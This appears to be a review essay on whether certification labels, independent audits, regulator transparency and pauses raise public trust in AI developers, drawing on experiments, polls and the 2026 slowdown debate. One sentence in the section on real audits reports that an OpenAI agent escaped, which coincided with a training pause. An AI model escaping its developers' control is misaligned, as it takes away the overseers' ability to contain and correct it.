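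The sample was fairly young (average age 32) and came from Telegram groups for people who take part in research. The researchers deliberately left out certification and government regulation, so they did not test audits. The closest feature they tested was the choice of standards. Moving from a company's own rules to national ones made much more difference than moving from national to international ones. People seem to have wanted the rules to come from outside the company without minding much who wrote them.

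### Labels for audited AI

Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023) tested how a label showing that an AI system has passed an outside audit affects people's trust in it. In *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, they surveyed 302 Swiss adults, representative of the population in age and gender. Each participant chose one high-stakes use of AI, such as screening job applicants, and one low-stakes use, such as recommending music, and rated their trust in both from 0 to 100. Participants then learned about the Digital Trust Label, an existing Swiss scheme in which outside auditors check 35 criteria, and rated the same systems again as if each had received the label.

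After participants read about the label, their average trust rose from 49 to 58 when the stakes were high and from 67 to 73 when they were low. But everyone saw the label, so without a comparison group we can't tell how much trust would have risen anyway. Participants rated the same system again just after reading about the label, so they could easily have guessed what the researchers hoped to find.

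de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, avoided this problem by showing a label to only some of their participants. Their first two experiments used 128 and 232 people, mostly young and living in Germany, who considered an invented AI system that decides which job applicants get an interview. On a seven-point scale, a simple label raised people's belief in the system's competence by about 1 point in the first experiment and 2 in the second. A more detailed label, which listed seven requirements for trustworthy AI, raised it by 2.6.

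The researchers recruited the third experiment's 846 participants to resemble the British population, so its results are a better guide than the second experiment's to how a whole population might react. The detailed label raised belief in the system's competence by about 0.8 points, which is substantial but less than a third of its effect in the second experiment. The label worked about equally well for high-stakes and low-stakes systems, whereas Scharowski and colleagues found a larger effect when the stakes were high.

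Labels can also harm products that lack them. Each participant in the third experiment rated two systems. Those who saw a label on one of them gave the unlabelled system 3.9 out of 7 for competence, while those who saw no labels gave the same system 4.2. A small developer still waiting for its audit could lose customers because a larger rival had been audited first.

However, de Almeida and colleagues explicitly told participants that the unlabelled system had not received a certificate, which shops and websites rarely do. Pfeuffer (2026), in *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, showed 100 people fictional smart fridges and voice assistants, some with a traffic-light label grading their trustworthiness from low to high. The better the grade, the more people trusted the product and the more they thought it was worth. They rated products without a label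 about the same as products with a middling grade.

A company that expects a bad grade would then do better to stay out of the scheme, if joining is voluntary and nobody points out the missing label. Employers in New York could similarly gain by not publishing an unflattering bias audit.

Pfeuffer also found that a product's grade did not affect what people thought of the brand. So an audit of one frontier model might make people more willing to use that model without making them trust the company's promises about the next one.

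*In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) reports a preregistered experiment in which seals generally did not change people's trust in AI systems. Trust did rise among people who trusted the institution behind the seal.

The effect of certification on trust may also fade as people use a product. OwnYourAI's *Certified But Imperfect*, a software vendor's summary of a study with the same title, describes 644 people who used an AI tool to identify bacterial infestations. A certificate at first made them trust the tool more and watch it less closely, but it had less influence once they had used the tool. That is reassuring for products that make frequent, visible mistakes, but not for rare catastrophic failures, because customers could use a model happily for a year without learning whether it would help someone build a weapon.

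### The audit, the auditor or the seal?

The evidence so far suggests that people respond mainly to the seal and the few sentences that explain it. None of these experiments compared a thorough audit with a superficial one. de Almeida and colleagues always described the same kind of certifier, a specialist foundation with a panel of experts, so their results cannot separate the effect of the auditor's reputation from that of the logo. Their detailed label did better than the simple one because it said more about the requirements, although the audit it described was no stricter.

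People do care who the auditor is when they think about it. The 12 people Scharowski and colleagues interviewed before their survey wanted auditors with no financial ties to the companies they certify. Interviewees for *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) also chose an unbiased third party most often, although some doubted that labels could create trust at all. In another experiment, consumers tended to approve more of non-profit certifiers than of for-profit ones.

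In a survey reported in Amtivo's *Britain's £5 Billion Trust Problem*, 32% of 1,560 British adults thought they recognised at least one of three trust marks that did not exist. Amtivo sells certification, so it benefits if people worry about fake marks, and the survey was not about AI. Still, the result suggests that a company could probably gain some trust from a seal that nobody had to earn. Perhaps for this reason, consumers have grown warier of seals on websites. *Why so skeptical?*, by Lins, Greulich and colleagues, examines why.

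### When regulators explain their decisions

Governments have tried to earn trust through openness for much longer than AI companies have, with mixed results. Cucciniello and colleagues reviewed 187 studies in 2017 and found that transparency reduced corruption and improved financial management more consistently than it increased trust. Grimmelikhuijsen, Herkes and colleagues cite experiments with conflicting results in *Can decision transparency increase citizen trust in regulatory agencies?* In one, people who learned how a local government made a decision trusted it more, but in others, openness made decisions seem less legitimate, especially on controversial subjects. In an experiment about school rules, giving the reasons for a decision made people more willing to accept it, but describing the discussions that led to it did not.

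Their own 2019 experiment is the most relevant to AI because it was about regulators. They had 1,546 Dutch adults each read about one of three agencies, which supervise financial markets, health care and education. A control group read only a general description of the agency. The others also read about a case in which the agency caught an organisation breaking the rules, gave it a year to improve and then punished it. Some of them also read how the agency had decided to punish it, why, or both.

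People who read about the case had more trust in the health and education inspectorates, but their trust in the financial regulator did not differ significantly. The effect was small, accounting for about 2% of the variation in trust. Giving the reasons helped more than other kinds of information only for the education inspectorate, whose decision people considered the most difficult.

Grimmelikhuijsen and colleagues attribute the gain in trust to transparency, but the control group never learned that the agency had punished anyone. Participants who did learn this may have trusted the agency more because it had been strict. Participants generally approved more of the punishment than of the second chance, which fits that explanation. To separate the effect of transparency from that of strictness, researchers would need a version in which the agency disclosed that it had let the offender go.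 An AI regulator might similarly gain trust by publishing a fine against a developer and lose it by publishing a list of complaints it had never investigated.

### What people tell pollsters

The Pew Research Center, Gallup and the Future of Life Institute have polled Americans about AI companies and the rules they should follow. KPMG and the University of Melbourne asked people in 47 countries about their trust in AI systems. The questions below are paraphrases.

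| Poll | Sample | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, August 2024 (published in 2025) | 5,410 US adults | How confident are you that US companies will develop and use AI responsibly? | 59% had little or no confidence |
| KPMG and Melbourne, winter 2024–25 | About 48,000 people | Would you be more willing to trust an AI system if it had safeguards such as monitoring, human oversight or independent checks? | About four in five said yes |
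| Gallup, spring 2025 | 3,128 US adults | Should the government keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or put speed first? | 80% chose rules and 9% chose speed |
| Gallup, same poll | Same | Who should test whether AI systems are safe? | 72% chose independent experts |
| Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 | 2,000 US adults | When, if ever, should companies develop superhuman AI? | 64% said not until it is proven safe and controllable, or never |

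All of these polls came before the break-ins, pauses and cancelled models of 2026, so opinion may have shifted since.

Support for a pause depends heavily on how the question is worded. In April 2023, YouGov told Americans that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for a six-month pause, and 69% supported one. Rethink Priorities, a research group, also mentioned people who opposed the pause, and found 51% support. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition, reports a figure of 64% that combines people who want to wait for proof of safety with people who never want superhuman AI. Gallup's question is more even-handed because respondents have to give something up, but Gallup didn't tell them how much slower AI would develop or what they would lose because of the delay.

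This support for rules and testing doesn't mean that people trust the companies. Someone may want outside tests because they expect a company to cheat if left to test itself. People may not trust the government to do the checking either. In the same Pew survey, 62% of Americans had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively.

The KPMG question seems to show that audits would raise trust, but it asks people to predict their own reactions, which people often do badly. Saying yes costs nothing, and a person who says no may feel careless. The question also supplies an ideal safeguard, with no named auditor, no fee from the company and no redactions. In real life, most people would never hear about the audit. (KPMG sells AI assurance, so it has an interest in the answer too.)

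Experiments show that people can want assurances about an AI system without trusting it much more when they get them. Wischnewski and colleagues found that participants wanted verification most from a seal, but they understood verification seals least, and seals in general did not raise their trust. In the survey by Scharowski and colleagues, 71% said a label would make them more likely to accept an AI's decision, but average trust rose by only 7 to 9 points out of 100.

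### Has a real audit or pause changed anyone's mind?

There appears to be no published study of whether a real audit, disclosure or pause by a frontier developer changed public trust in that company.

Even with good polls, researchers would have had trouble isolating the effect of the 2026 pauses on trust. Most people who heard that OpenAI had paused training in September also heard that one of its agents had escaped. If trust had fallen, the escape would have been the obvious reason, and the pause might still have prevented a larger fall.

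Trust also changes for reasons unrelated to disclosure or audits. In polls by Gallup and Bentley University, the share of Americans who trusted businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly rose from 21% in 2023 to 31% in 2025. More people were using AI by then, and *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of public attitudes, reports that people familiar with AI tend to trust it more. A company that published its first audit during those years could have mistaken this general rise for an effect of the audit.

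A researcher could get a clearer answer by randomly choosing some people to read about a real audit, such as METR's review of Anthropic's risk report, and asking them some weeks later how much they trust the company. Their answers could then be compared with those of people who had not read about the audit. The experiment should include audits with bad results. If people trust a company more whatever the audit found, they are responding to the fact that it was audited, not to the findings.

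### The reaction to the September slowdown call

In September 2026, the leaders of several large AI companies backed Amodei's call for a slowdown. Many critics became more suspicious of the companies, the opposite of what we would expect if admitting danger and asking for oversight made a company more trusted. *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* (Olson, 2026) collects the reasons, but it draws them from investors, officials and people in the industry, so it is not evidence of what the public thought.

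Money was one reason. While warning that AI might destroy humanity, Anthropic was preparing for a stock market listing that many expected to raise $100 billion at a valuation of $2 trillion. David Sacks and the venture capitalist Bill Gurley argued that a slowdown arranged by the leading companies could preserve their lead. Businesses that save money by using open-weight models, many of them Chinese, feared losing access to them under new rules.

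The offer of outside checks did not win over critics, because they distrusted the checkers too. Anthropic had pointed to METR as a possible evaluator, but Olson reports that sceptics considered METR's financial and personal ties to Anthropic a "non-starter" for Anthropic's competitors. This resembles what Wischnewski and colleagues found with seals, since an evaluator can hardly make people trust a company if they don't trust the evaluator.

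More information would have answered few of these objections. The technology investor Gavin Baker said that Amodei was surely sincere, but that the proposals would be good for Anthropic's business in the long run. "I do not want a few humans in control of intelligence," he wrote. A more detailed system card would not have won him over, because he already believed Amodei and objected to how much power the companies would have. Only a change in the proposals could address that, such as letting someone other than the leading companies choose the evaluators and set the rules.

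A company can also try to show good faith by giving something up, but this builds trust only if outsiders can see the sacrifice. Outsiders could not see that Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining was a sacrifice.

### Is more trust the right goal?

The philosopher Onora O'Neill has argued since her 2002 BBC Reith Lectures that societies should want people and institutions to be trustworthy, and the public to be able to tell which ones are, rather than simply try to increase trust. On this view, a campaign to restore trust in a dishonest company would do harm.

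Most of the experiments on labels cannot show whether people's trust was warranted, because the products were imaginary and had no real trustworthiness to compare it with. A higher rating counts as a success even if the label is meaningless. One person whom Scharowski and colleagues interviewed worried that a label without accuracy figures could lead to "blind trust".

TRUSTe, an American company, sold privacy certificates to websites. In 2011, the economist Benjamin Edelman reported that certified sites were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as uncertified ones. Dubious sites had the most to gain from a certificate, and TRUSTe did not keep enough of them out. The Federal Trade Commission later found that the company had skipped more than 1,000 of the annual checks it had promised to make.

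How much a certificate tells customers about safety depends on the auditor. Suppose 80 of 100 AI products are safe. A strict auditor certifies 72 of the safe products and 2 of the unsafe ones, so a customer who picks a certified product has a 97% chance of getting a safe one. A lenient auditor certifies all 80 safe products and 16 of the 20 unsafe ones, so the chance is 83%, barely above the 80% chance from picking at random. If both auditors use an attractive logo, customers may trust their certificates equally.

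One reason to care about trust anyway is that regulation is hard to sustain without it. Grimmelikhuijsen and colleagues point out that regulators depend heavily on voluntary compliance, and that organisations may feel more pressure to comply when citizens trust the regulator and follow its advice. Voters would also have to accept the downsides of a long slowdown, such as delays to new medicines, because of dangers that few of them can assess themselves. Amodei's "Race to the Top" also works only if people can tell careful developers from careless ones.

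These are good reasons to want the public to trust regulators and auditors, but much weaker reasons to want it to trust developers. A regulator may even earn trust by showing that a developer doesn't deserve it. The Dutch inspectorates may have earned trust in a similar way when people read that the inspectorates had punished someone.

Some evidence suggests that people believe a label's low grade. In Pfeuffer's experiment, people trusted a product with a low grade less than one with no label. A scheme for frontier AI could also use grades, for instance by publishing each audit's assurance level with its findings. But it would have to give developers poor grades when they deserved them, because if every company passed, the public could not tell whether the companies were careful or the auditors were lenient.
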